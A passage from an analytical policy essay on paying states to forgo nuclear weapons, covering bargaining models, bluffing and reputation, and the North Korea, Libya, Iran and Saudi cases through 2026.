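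The technology may have helped some states toward a weapon, even if the promise of it brought them into the treaty. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examined more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programs and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Fuhrmann's earlier dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, argued that aid creates a body of nuclear experts and officials, which makes a government more willing to start a weapons program. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow later linked the IAEA's help with nuclear fuel technology to a higher risk of weapons programs.

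*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) covers only the most sensitive kinds of nuclear help: weapon design and construction, large amounts of bomb material, and plants that could make such material. Twelve states received such help between 1958 and 1997. Kroenig estimates that it raised a state's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons about eightfold, and more than fourfold among states that already had a weapons program.

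The direction of this effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain. Only nine states acquired nuclear weapons in the period Kroenig studied, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help. Some suppliers were also trying to strengthen the recipient rather than to secure its restraint, as the Soviet Union was when it sent China parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants in the late 1950s. Kroenig did not count power reactors, so the results are not evidence against the ordinary civilian aid the treaty promises.

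Miller found that countries building or running power reactors were not significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Twenty-eight countries had nuclear energy programs and never sought a bomb. Of the seventeen countries that sought one after 1954, only five had already begun a nuclear energy program. Only Argentina already had a power reactor running, and historians dispute whether it wanted a weapon.

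One explanation is that a nuclear energy program gives outsiders more to watch, because it involves foreign suppliers, visible sites and, usually, inspectors. A state that wants a bomb may therefore do better without an energy program. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons program in Iraq and thought that a bomb by the 1990s would depend on a foreign reactor. Iraq instead worked on enriching uranium, largely without outsiders' knowledge, and was probably a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work.

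Nuclear energy also gives a state something to lose. Thirty-one countries had nuclear power programs when Miller wrote, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Most of the others therefore depended on imports that suppliers could stop. In the running example, if aid cuts the build cost from 0.9 to 0.5, the risk of losing electricity worth about 0.04 a year is enough to bring the cash price of restraint back down to 0.30.

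Fuhrmann's results probably differ partly because he studied cooperation agreements, which cover training and research as well as power plants. Governments that already want a bomb have good reason to sign them. Fuhrmann also found that joining the treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons program. The evidence suggests that a payer should offer power reactors that run on imported fuel, but not enrichment or reprocessing plants.

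### What aid reveals about the recipient

It is still odd that a payer would choose aid that speeds up a weapon when it could offer something else. Spaniel (2022), in *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining*, suggests that giving such aid lets the payer work with the recipient's scientists, get a sense of how good they are, and adjust its other concessions accordingly.

Suppose again that the payer does not know whether the build cost is 0.9 or 0.5, and thinks the two equally likely. Its best choice is the safe offer of about 0.34, which leaves it with 0.656 a year. If it knew the build cost, it could offer only 0.30 to the less competent builder, whose cost is 0.9, and would get 0.678 a year on average. Aid that revealed the build cost would be worth giving even if it also lowered that cost by 0.1 in either case, because the payer would then get 0.667, which is still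 more than 0.656.

The risk is that aid misleads the payer about the builder's competence. Suppose the payer is 70 percent sure that the builder is competent, so it would make the safe offer if it gave no aid. It then helps with a reactor project whose outcome is misleading one time in five. If the project goes badly, the payer should think it 63 percent likely that the builder is incompetent, and it cuts its offer to 0.30. A competent builder that had bad luck with the reactor will take the 0.30 and build the weapon, although it would have accepted the safe offer.

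## Whether paying one state invites others to threaten to build

A payer that misjudges one builder's competence loses money on one deal. If other governments are watching, it may also attract new claims.

Paying a state for restraint rewards it for threatening to build, which gives every government that could plausibly make the same threat a reason to do so. States that kept to the rules get nothing, and their leaders look foolish for not having asked for payment. As more states make the threat, the payer could end up facing more weapons programs than if it had refused the first one. Perry's review rejected "buying" North Korean restraint partly for this reason. Even Volpe (2017), who argues in *Atomic Inducements* for buying out allies' nuclear programs, admits a "high risk of moral hazard", meaning that the reward may encourage the behavior it is supposed to stop.

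The objection combines three separate effects. States that would never build may pretend that they will, other states may start programs to get paid, and a state already being paid may demand more.

### States that would never build

Suppose a government threatens to build unless it is paid, and the payer cannot tell whether the threat is real. The government may be the builder from the running example, which needs 0.30 a year to hold back, or it may be a bluffer, a state that would never build, perhaps because it would lose an ally's protection. A bluffer will settle for 0.20, the share it can get with its present strength.

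The payer has to choose between offering 0.30 and offering 0.20. It can't withhold everything for a year, as it could with a known builder, because a bluffer has no weapon coming and would rather fight. The payer's yearly values are:

| Payer's offer | Against a real builder | Against a bluffer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

The 0.62 comes from keeping 0.80 for the one year in which the builder builds and 0.60 a year after that. Paying therefore gains the payer 0.08 a year against a real builder and loses it 0.10 against a bluffer. If q is the probability that the threat is real, the payer should pay only when

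0.08q ≥ 0.10(1 − q),

which means that q must be at least 5/9, or about 56 percent. The payer can tolerate four bluffers for every five real builders.

Imitators lower q. Suppose three states threaten to build, and the payer knows that two of them mean it but not which two. Paying all three leaves it 0.06 a year better off than refusing them all. The payments then attract another bluffer, and q falls from two-thirds to one-half. Paying all four would leave the payer 0.04 a year worse off than refusing, so it refuses. The newcomer gets nothing, and the two states that had been holding back in return for payment now build.

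A state has less reason to bluff if a failed bluff would hurt it. Suppose a state loses 0.05 a year after a failed bluff because suppliers and allies no longer trust it. A successful bluff brings in 0.10 a year, so bluffing is worthwhile only if it works more than one time in three.

### Programs started in order to be paid

The payer could ignore verbal threats and pay only states that have built something. *Playing With Proliferation* (Volpe 2024) notes that plants for making bomb material are so expensive and risky to own that they screen out opportunistic bluffers. But paying states that have these plants also gives states a reason to build them.

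In the running example, this reason is weaker than it looks. A state with a build cost of 1.8 has no credible threat and gets 0.20 a year. Suppose it spends 0.9 this year to complete half the program. Finishing the weapon would then cost only another 0.9, so the lowest price of its restraint rises to 0.30 a year, starting next year. The extra 0.10 a year is worth 0.9 today, which is exactly what the state spent, so it only breaks even. A state that is already being paid also breaks even if it secretly advances its program to raise its price, because each 0.1 it spends raises the value of its later payments by 0.1.

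This holds only if the payer sticks to the lowest price. If it pays 0.33, the middle of the range that suits both sides, the state that spent 0.9 gets back 1.17. The state also profits if its plant has civilian uses. A plant that produces reactor fuel worth 0.3 leaves the state 0.3 ahead even at the lowest price.

Volpe's dissertation, *Proliferation Persuasion* (2015), concluded that states rarely acquire such plants just to have something to trade. They usually want electricity or the option of building a weapon, and then find that the plant also helps them bargain.

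A paid state can also ask for more. The payer might agree, since it would pay up to 0.36 to stop the state from building. But a state that receives 0.30 gains nothing by building, so if its costs and prospects have not changed, the payer can treat the new demand as a bluff.

### A reputation for refusing

The argument for never paying has a counterpart in economics. In a 1978 puzzle by Reinhard Selten, a chain store has branches in twenty towns, and a local rival in each town decides in turn whether to open a competing shop. The chain loses less by sharing a market than by fighting a price war. In the last town it has no later rivals to deter, so it shares. Fighting the nineteenth rival therefore wouldn't keep the last one out, so the chain shares there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Selten doubted that a real chain would behave this way, since it could fight early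 to frighten the other rivals. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed that fighting early makes sense if the rivals see even a small chance that the chain will always fight.

The same logic can favor refusing to pay. The payer loses 0.08 a year, or 0.8 in total, by refusing a real builder, but saves 1.0 for each bluffer that keeps quiet as a result. Refusing is therefore worthwhile if it deters one bluffer that would otherwise have come forward within two years.

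The comparison does not hold for real builders. When a shopkeeper decides not to enter, the chain keeps the whole town, but a real builder that expects no payment builds the weapon. To deter real builders, the payer needs a reputation for attacking or imposing heavy sanctions. In the running example, the payer would lose 1.5 in total by fighting instead of making a deal.

Daniel Treisman's "Rational Appeasement" (2004) adds that fighting one challenger may make a state look determined but leaves it with fewer resources to fight the next. Treisman argues that a state with limited resources may do better to buy off some challengers and save its strength for others. Britain did something like this in the early 1900s, when it let the United States control a future canal across Central America and later brought warships home to face Germany.

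Suppose three builders threaten a payer at once. A war would cost the payer 0.05 a year instead of 0.15, so its threat to attack is believable, but it has forces for only one war. It can hold one builder to 0.20 by threatening it and pay the other two 0.30 each. This costs 0.20 a year more than if all three had settled for 0.20. If the payer offers everyone 0.20 on principle, two of them build, and it loses 0.36 a year compared with all three settling. Paying two builders the higher amount is therefore better by 0.16 a year, enough to cover one new bluffer but not two.

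Treisman's case for paying is strongest when outsiders can see the payer refusing another state's demands. If the payer pays everyone who asks, outsiders have no reason to think it is saving its strength to resist others.

### What states have won by threatening to build

Volpe found that threats to build have failed more often than they have worked. His dissertation lists seven states that had a working enrichment or reprocessing plant and explicitly tied the plant's future to a demand: Italy, West Germany, Japan, Pakistan, North Korea, Libya and Iran. The list can't be used to calculate a success rate, because it leaves out states that made threats without such a plant. The table shows some of the attempts by American allies and partners, including two by South Korea, which did not meet Volpe's criteria for the list.

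| State | What it wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1960s | A share in control of NATO's nuclear forces | A permanent seat in NATO's nuclear planning group |
| Japan, 1964–70 | The return of Okinawa and stronger defense commitments | It got both and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| South Korea, 1970s | New security commitments | Washington blocked its purchase of reprocessing technology |
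| Pakistan, from the late 1970s | More military aid | It got more aid and later built the bomb |
| South Korea, 2023 | Stronger protection against North Korea | A new body for regular talks on nuclear weapons |

Japan had the clearest success. By 1965 American officials thought Japan was unlikely to build a bomb soon, but worried it might reconsider if the alliance weakened or China became more dangerous. Japanese leaders encouraged this worry by hinting that they wanted to keep the option open, and Prime Minister Sato discreetly linked it to the return of Okinawa. The threat probably helped, but Washington had other reasons to return the island, including the need for Japanese goodwill toward its bases there.

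A state with too little capability is easy to ignore or stop. South Korea could not produce bomb material in the 1970s, and the United States threatened to reconsider the whole security relationship if Seoul bought a reprocessing plant from France. A state with too much capability has to give up more before anyone will believe its promise, and by then its program employs scientists and officials who will resist the cuts. North Korea could offer a simple freeze in 1994, but offering one became much harder once it had produced large amounts of plutonium.

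Volpe therefore describes leverage as rising until a state can first produce bomb material, then falling. Much of the apparent conflict with Bas and Coe, who found deals unlikely in the middle of a program, comes from how they divide up a program. A state that can make bomb material is midway along Volpe's scale but near the end of theirs. They still disagree about the final stretch, where Bas and Coe expect the largest concessions and Volpe expects leverage to fall. Volpe's evidence comes from a handful of cases, too few to settle the matter.

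If Volpe is right, copying a state that was paid is slow and expensive. Most states that might bluff have too little capability for their threats to work, and acquiring more takes years. Japan took eight years to get its first centrifuge plant running with foreign help, and Iran took seventeen under the tighter export controls that followed India's 1974 test.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia is a hard case for this reassuring view. In 2015 it promised to match Iran's enrichment capability. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, interprets this as an attempt to get a defense treaty and conventional weapons from Washington. In 2023 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman repeated that the kingdom would have to get a bomb if Iran did. Volpe wrote in 2024 that the threat had brought no benefits, because the kingdom had no real latency and would lose its foreign suppliers if it tried to build.

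Yet according to several reports, the Biden administration had at least considered supporting enrichment on Saudi soil before the Hamas attack of October 2023, as part of a wider agreement with Israel. In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a civilian nuclear agreement, along with a bilateral safeguards agreement, according to *Saudi Arabia, USA sign nuclear agreements* (World Nuclear News, 2026). *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia* (De Guzman, 2026) reported that the civilian agreement could lead to uranium enrichment in the kingdom. On December 3, *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (AGSI, 2026) said that the agreement would probably come into force later that month, though the next Congress could still make it difficult to carry out.

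The kingdom's other sources of leverage probably mattered more than a threat it had been making for over a decade. Volpe points to its influence over oil prices, its purchases of American weapons, its value to a regional settlement and the possibility that it would move closer to Russia or China. Other governments may still conclude that the threat worked, and whether they imitate it depends on what they believe.

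An enrichment plant would also be a strange payment for restraint, because it lowers the recipient's cost of building. If a state has a build cost of 1.8 and the payer gives it a plant that saves 0.9, the state's price rises from 0.20 to 0.30, and a state that had been bluffing becomes one that would build. Volpe warned that if Washington supported Saudi enrichment, it would have to make further concessions later to keep the kingdom from moving toward a bomb. He also expected South Korea, and perhaps Poland, to ask for the same technology.

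States that have already given up enrichment may want to reopen their own deals. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in its 2009 agreement with the United States. The agreement lets it seek new terms if Washington treats another Middle Eastern state more favorably, and it could do so without threatening anyone.

### The same terms for everyone

A state gains nothing by threatening to build if it would get the same terms without the threat. The Non-Proliferation Treaty works partly this way, since it promises civilian nuclear technology to every member that gives up the bomb.

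Uniform terms are expensive if they have to satisfy the most reluctant state. Suppose that three states would each agree not to build for a payment of 1, a fourth for 5 and a fifth for 20, and that the payer values each state's restraint at 10. The fifth state's restraint would cost more than it is worth to the payer, so the treaty needs to satisfy only the other four. Uniform terms would have to pay each of them 5, or 20 in all. Paying each of them 1 under the treaty and privately giving the fourth state another 4 would cost only 8.

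The model in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) separates states by how hard they are to satisfy. The states that are easiest to satisfy join on the treaty's terms alone, as Mexico and Peru did. States that are harder to satisfy get something extra, such as the protection the United States gave its NATO allies. The state offering the concessions leaves out the most reluctant states and may punish them.

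Verdier assumes that everyone knows how much each state would lose by not building, so no state can bluff. In practice, states can bluff when they can negotiate private concessions on top of a general treaty. A state that would have joined for concessions worth 1 can claim to need 5, and Japan may have been partly bluffing when it bargained before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A general treaty limits bluffing only to the extent that the state offering concessions refuses to add to its terms.

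Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, explain that the superpowers could enforce the treaty only because they had to coerce so few states. Most states complied willingly because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers to one with many. In 1963, for example, Sweden's prime minister told the United States that his country could build a bomb quickly but had no desire to, though this would depend on West Germany. The superpowers had to coerce the few states that wanted the bomb whatever others did.

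The United States and the Soviet Union also had to work together to share the burden and to keep either from exploiting the other's restraint. Their collusion makes bluffing less attractive, because a state that one superpower turns down can't expect a better offer from the other. Coe and Vaynman found support for their theory in data on how the superpowers reacted to states that stayed out of the treaty or broke it. They conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the treaty regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

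Historians and political scientists debated this account in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017). Coe and Vaynman trace the collusion to the trouble that newly armed allies, such as France and China, had caused their patrons. Leopoldo Nuti gave more weight to the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States, and to Soviet fear of a nuclear West Germany. This disagreement is about why the collusion began, and it does little to weaken the claim that the collusion limited threats to build.

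Julia Macdonald asked in the same forum whether the system could survive without two cooperating superpowers. It did at first. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland argue in *A subtle call to greatness* that American efforts against proliferation grew stronger after the Cold War, because reluctant states could no longer use the superpowers' rivalry to escape pressure. But Petrovics (2026) warns in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* that growing competition among the great powers is now eroding the whole system. A state that can credibly turn to China or Russia has less to lose if its bluff against the United States fails.

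### How much imitation there has been

In 1975 the CIA predicted that more states would exploit their ability to build nuclear weapons without building them. Volpe calls the prediction prescient, but he lists only Pakistan, North Korea, Libya and Iran as doing so over the next forty years. He counts a few dozen states that have built enrichment or reprocessing plants, so most of them never openly used the threat of building weapons to bargain.

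The later states also show little sign of having copied the earlier ones. Libya offered to give up its program because it wanted to end sanctions and avoid regime change. Iran began negotiating after the exposure of its secret facilities put it at risk of attack. Both had urgent reasons to bargain regardless of what North Korea received in 1994. South Korea's second attempt came almost fifty years after its first had failed, and after North Korea's arsenal had grown much larger.

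This suggests that occasional payments do not lead many other states to make similar threats, at least when a believable threat requires an expensive plant and a failed threat brings punishment. The record provides much less evidence about a policy of paying regularly, because Washington more often refused and sometimes retaliated. It also leaves out threats that governments made in private and then dropped.

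## Deals with adversaries: North Korea, Libya and Iran

Between 1994 and 2015 the United States made restraint deals with three governments it regarded as enemies. North Korea and Iran cut back their programs and later expanded them again. Libya gave up its program completely, and its ruler died within eight years.

### North Korea: a freeze in return for reactors

By 1994 North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon, a plant that could extract plutonium from the reactor's used fuel, and two larger reactors under construction. American intelligence agencies thought the country might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. The larger reactors, once finished, could have produced enough for dozens more a year.

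The October 1994 deal, called the Agreed Framework, put the freeze under IAEA inspection and required North Korea to dismantle the plants later. The two reactors it was promised were light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making bombs and run on enriched fuel that North Korea would have had to import. The exchange was to happen in steps. Before the key nuclear parts arrived, for instance, North Korea had to let inspectors work out how much plutonium it had made.

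| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| North Korea freezes its plutonium plants | It kept them shut until the end of 2002 |
| North Korea stores about 8,000 used fuel rods | It let American teams seal them in cans, but the rods never left the country |
| The United States supplies 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year | The oil came until late 2002, often behind schedule |
| The United States arranges two reactors, with a target date of 2003 | Builders poured the first concrete for the reactor buildings in August 2002, and KEDO ended the project in 2006 |
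| Both sides start reducing trade barriers within three months | Washington eased a few sanctions in 1995 and most of the rest in 2000 |

Much of the delay began in Washington, where Republicans won control of Congress two weeks after the signing. Many of them opposed paying for the oil. South Korea and Japan had agreed to pay most of the reactors' estimated cost of $4.6 billion. But South Korea held up the work after a North Korean submarine carrying commandos ran aground on its coast in 1996, and Japan held up its share of the money after North Korea fired a missile over it in 1998.

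Meanwhile North Korea had started on a second route to the bomb. In the late 1990s it obtained centrifuges for enriching uranium from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The Agreed Framework named only the plutonium plants, but it also committed North Korea to carrying out a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas had renounced enrichment.

In October 2002 American diplomats confronted North Korea about the program and reported that North Korean officials had admitted to it, which North Korea later denied. KEDO stopped the oil shipments the next month. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and restarted its reactor soon afterwards. It then extracted the plutonium from the stored fuel rods, enough for several bombs, and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

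The United States fell behind on its commitments first, taking more than five years to lift most of the trade barriers. But North Korea broke the more important promise, since the payments were meant to secure nuclear restraint.

### Why the Agreed Framework failed

Lawrence (2020), in *Normalization by Other Means*, sorts the usual explanations into two groups. In the first, North Korea was buying time and planned to cheat all along. In the second, North Korea did cheat, but the United States cheated too by delivering late.

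The first explanation does not fit what happened to the plutonium. The stored rods were the quickest way to a bomb, and North Korea left them alone for eight years. It also let its two large unfinished reactors decay so badly that it never completed them. The dates are a problem for the second explanation, because North Korea was probably dealing with Khan's network several years before the 2003 target for the promised reactors, although those reactors were already behind schedule by then. North Korea may have kept to the part of the deal that inspectors could see while preparing a hidden substitute in case the deal failed.

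Lawrence thinks both camps misunderstand the reactors by treating them as a bribe. Coal or oil power stations would have been cheaper, quicker to build and easier to connect to North Korea's grid. Yet North Korea made light-water reactors one of its top demands, although it could not fuel or run them without continual help from the West. Lawrence found no sign in 178 American documents from June 1993 to October 1994 that the two sides negotiated over this choice, though another account records one brief American attempt to raise alternatives.

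In Lawrence's view, the reactors were meant to solve a commitment problem. North Korea wanted a peace treaty, normal relations and an end to sanctions, but its plutonium was the main reason Washington was talking to it. Once it gave up the plutonium, it would have no guarantee that the Americans would stay interested. Building the reactors would take years of joint work and billions of dollars, and running them would leave North Korea dependent on imported fuel. Both sides would therefore have something to lose from a return to hostility. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, told Lawrence that the aim was to "hardwire us all in."

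In Lawrence's account, American critics made the project politically impossible to fund by describing it as a reward for bad behavior. Lawrence nevertheless concludes that the approach rolled back North Korea's weapons capability and influenced its later decisions.

The argument explains the choice of reactors better than a bribe does, but it relies partly on the memories of American negotiators, who have reason to defend their work. North Korea may also have wanted the reactors for prestige, since the Soviet Union had promised it some in 1985. A large project shows commitment only if the payer makes progress on it, and North Korea could see how little had been built at the site.

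The reactors were also a slow form of payment. At an annual discount factor of 0.9, a reactor due in nine years is worth 39 percent as much as one delivered today, and a further five-year delay cuts that to 23 percent. The oil had more immediate value. Volpe writes that the regime's survival briefly depended on the energy imports and that Washington knew this.

The two sides tried again in 2007, when North Korea agreed to disable its plants in return for energy aid worth a million tons of fuel oil. It blew up the cooling tower at Yongbyon in June 2008, but the talks broke down that December over how inspectors would check its declarations.

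### Libya: complete disarmament

On December 19, 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. In January an aircraft took about 25 tons of equipment and documents to the United States, including a bomb design from Khan's network. A ship carried away more than 1,000 tons in March. Libya also destroyed over 3,000 empty chemical bombs.

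Little of the nuclear equipment was close to being useful. Libya had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges but had got only a few simpler ones running, and much of what it had bought was still in crates.

The United States ended its travel ban in February 2004, most trade sanctions in April and its freeze on Libyan assets in September. It restored full diplomatic relations and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006. The UN had already lifted its sanctions in September 2003, after Libya agreed to pay up to $2.7 billion to the families of those killed in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, so some of the relief was in return for settling that case.

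Qaddafi came to think that he had given up his weapons program for too little. In November 2009 his government stopped the last shipment of highly enriched uranium, about 5 kilograms in used reactor fuel, as it was about to leave for Russia. Libyan officials complained that the promised rewards had not arrived, and the containers sat at an airfield for a month. Libya had so little of its program left that it had almost nothing else to withhold.

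Vice President Dick Cheney credited the deal to the invasion of Iraq. Libya made its first approach in March 2003, as the invasion was about to begin, and announced its decision six days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. But Libya had offered to discuss its chemical weapons in secret talks in 1999, when it faced no threat of invasion. The Clinton administration chose to settle Lockerbie first. Officials from that period gave more credit to sanctions, which kept American companies and equipment out of Libya's oil industry.

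Other accounts stress the assurances Qaddafi received. President Bush promised that leaders who gave up such weapons would find "an open path to better relations", which Qaddafi could take to mean that he would stay in power.

The dates suggest that sanctions started the bargaining and that fear of invasion sped it up. Neither would have been enough if Qaddafi had expected to be overthrown whether or not he made a deal. Libya was not firmly committed for most of the talks. In October 2003, seven months after they began, Western governments intercepted a ship taking centrifuge parts to Libya, and only afterwards did Libya let in the first American and British experts.

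### The lesson other governments drew from Qaddafi's fall

In March 2011 Western air forces began attacking Qaddafi's troops under a UN resolution to protect civilians during an uprising. Within days, North Korea's foreign ministry described the 2003 deal as a way of disarming Libya before invading it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, held Qaddafi up as a warning the same month. Rebels killed Qaddafi that October. When the American national security adviser John Bolton recommended a "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, North Korea threatened to pull out of a planned summit with President Trump.

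The warning is partly misleading. Libya had no bomb to give up in 2003, and the exposure of Khan's network soon afterwards would have made it hard to acquire one by 2011. The Western governments attacked over Qaddafi's treatment of the rebels, not his weapons. Libya had also broken its own promise by hiding several hundred chemical shells, which its new government later declared.

The reason for the attack hardly matters to another ruler, though. Libya's deal made an attack over weapons less likely but didn't protect Qaddafi from an attack over something else, and a bomb might have protected him from both. The attack makes it harder for Washington to offer North Korea a believable assurance today, but it can't explain why North Korea built nuclear weapons, because North Korea had already tested two by 2009, before the attack.

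### Iran's 2015 deal

Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz became publicly known in August 2002. Volpe notes that over the next decade Iran expanded its capacity to enrich uranium instead of building a weapon as quickly as it could. By 2015 it had about 19,000 centrifuges and could have made enough material for one bomb in two or three months.

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran accepted these limits:

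- It would run 5,060 centrifuges, and keep no more than 6,104 installed, for ten years.
- It would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, suitable for power reactors, for fifteen years. Bombs usually need about 90 percent.
- It would cut its stock of enriched uranium from about 10 tons to 300 kilograms, also for fifteen years.
- It would fill the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete, so that the reactor could not produce plutonium for bombs.
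- It would let inspectors monitor its centrifuge workshops for twenty years and its uranium supply for twenty-five.

Together these limits extended the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb to about a year.

Iran had to act before it received sanctions relief. In December 2015 it shipped about 11 tons of low-enriched uranium material to Russia. On January 16, 2016, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the required steps, and the UN, the European Union and the United States lifted their main nuclear sanctions the same day. Iran regained access to frozen money, and the US Treasury thought Iran could freely use a little over $50 billion of it. Iran's oil exports roughly doubled.

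The agreement made it easy to punish Iran. If one of the other parties complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. No comparable procedure protected Iran if the United States stopped complying.

IAEA inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, with small exceptions. In 2016, its stock of heavy water, which some reactors use, twice rose slightly above the 130-ton limit. Iran complained that it was not getting the full benefits it was owed in return. Many foreign banks stayed away because they still feared American penalties, and Iranian officials accused Washington of discouraging business.

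President Trump withdrew from the deal on May 8, 2018, and restored American sanctions in August and November. His administration objected mainly to the deal's expiry dates and to what it left out, such as Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. Documents that Israel had taken from a Tehran warehouse described Iran's past work on a bomb. Inspectors later found traces of uranium at places Iran had not declared, apparently mostly from work before 2004. The documents and traces were good evidence that Iran had lied about its past, but they did not show that Iran was breaking the 2015 limits.

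Critics of the deal made the serious argument that after fifteen years Iran could have enriched as much as it liked and kept the sanctions relief. Defenders replied that Iran would still be bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections, and that the United States could threaten new sanctions then, as it had before. The American withdrawal in 2018 was a poor answer to this problem because it gave Iran a reason to drop the limits long before they expired.

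### From the American withdrawal to the June 2025 war

Iran stayed within the limits for another year. Britain, France and Germany set up a company to help Iran trade without American banks, but it completed only one transaction. From May 2019 Iran broke the limits one at a time and offered to reverse each step if sanctions relief was restored. It enriched uranium to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April, and reduced inspectors' access.

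President Biden tried to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022. Iran asked for a guarantee that the United States would not leave again under the next president, which Biden could not give. In the running example, a yearly risk of cancellation above one in six rules out a deal, and that yearly risk adds up to slightly more than even odds over a four-year presidential term. After 2018, an Iranian government could reasonably have put the risk that high.

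The United States and Iran began new talks in April 2025. On June 12 the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its obligations to inspectors, and Iran told the agency that it had another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Israel attacked on June 13, two days before the next round of talks, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. The twelve-day war destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

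The strikes also made the program harder to monitor. Inspectors had planned to visit the Isfahan plant on the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

In August 2025, shortly before the procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran was due to expire, Britain, France and Germany started it. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran argued that the three governments had no right to use the procedure because they had failed to deliver the promised relief. The sanctions returned at the end of September.

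### The 2026 memorandum and the latest offers

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and killed Khamenei in the opening strikes. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at American bases, and tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz, a route for much of the world's oil and gas. A ceasefire followed in April, and in mid-June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum.

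Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) gives the terms as an American official read them to reporters. Washington would immediately start lifting its naval blockade and let Iran export oil, and would release frozen Iranian funds. Iran would use its "best efforts" to let merchant ships through the strait and would leave its nuclear program as it was.

The two sides left the larger exchange to a final deal, due within 60 days. The United States would end all sanctions and help arrange at least $300 billion for rebuilding Iran. Iran would at a minimum dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. They postponed deciding whether Iran could keep enriching. Because the memorandum also covered the war and the strait, the $300 billion was only partly a price for nuclear restraint, and nobody had explained where the money would come from.

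The memorandum collapsed in less than a month. *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages* (Krauss, 2026) traces the collapse to the clause on shipping. Iran thought the clause allowed it to manage traffic through the strait and perhaps charge tolls after 60 days. The United States disagreed and set up another route along the coast of Oman. Iran attacked ships using that route, and the United States responded with air strikes, canceled the oil waivers and restored the blockade.

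Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026) reported that each government accused the other of breaking the memorandum first. Firing on merchant ships is hard to reconcile with even a vague promise of safe passage. But both sides had also signed a text that let each believe it had won the argument over the strait. Because the nuclear talks were tied to that argument, a dispute over shipping could end them too.

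In September Iran proposed a seven-day plan to reopen the strait and resume nuclear talks if Washington lifted the blockade, eased oil sanctions and released frozen assets. Trump rejected it, according to ynet's *Trump rejects Iran’s seven-day ceasefire plan, sees renewed bombing after midterms* (2026). Days later, American officials told Ravid that Trump would ease sanctions and release funds in return for concrete nuclear steps (*Trump offers Iran economic relief for concrete nuclear concessions*, 2026). One of them said the sides still disagreed about "who takes which steps first."

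Iran later shortened its plan to two days, as its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, explained in Xinhua's *Iranian FM says Tehran ready for talks with U.S* (2026). The United States would act on the first day, and Iran would reopen the strait and start negotiating on the second. The shorter plan reduces the time in which Iran could take the concessions and do nothing. Washington's main problem remains that after two days it would have given up much of its leverage without receiving a nuclear concession.

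Iran also sent a nuclear proposal through Qatar in November. A senior Iranian official said that Iran would discuss it only after the United States met seven demands, according to Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026). The demands include an end to sanctions, the release of frozen assets and reparations for the war. The United States wants nuclear concessions at the start.

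The most urgent nuclear issue is a stock of 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, most of it probably underground at Isfahan. Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) says it would be enough for up to 11 weapons if enriched further. Iran's security chief has ruled out sending the uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Diluting it inside Iran would be easier to reverse than the 2015 shipment to Russia, though Iran would need working centrifuges to enrich it again.

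Inspectors cannot currently check Iran's uranium stock. Iran told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran may be hiding something, but it also has an obvious reason to keep the uranium's location secret from governments that have bombed its nuclear sites.

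On December 6, Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) quoted Araghchi as saying that Iran was ready for either talks or another war. He said the United States could earn Iran's trust by meeting the seven demands, or by taking smaller steps that would let the two sides discuss them. The second option could allow a phased exchange, but neither government had agreed to act first.

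### The deals compared

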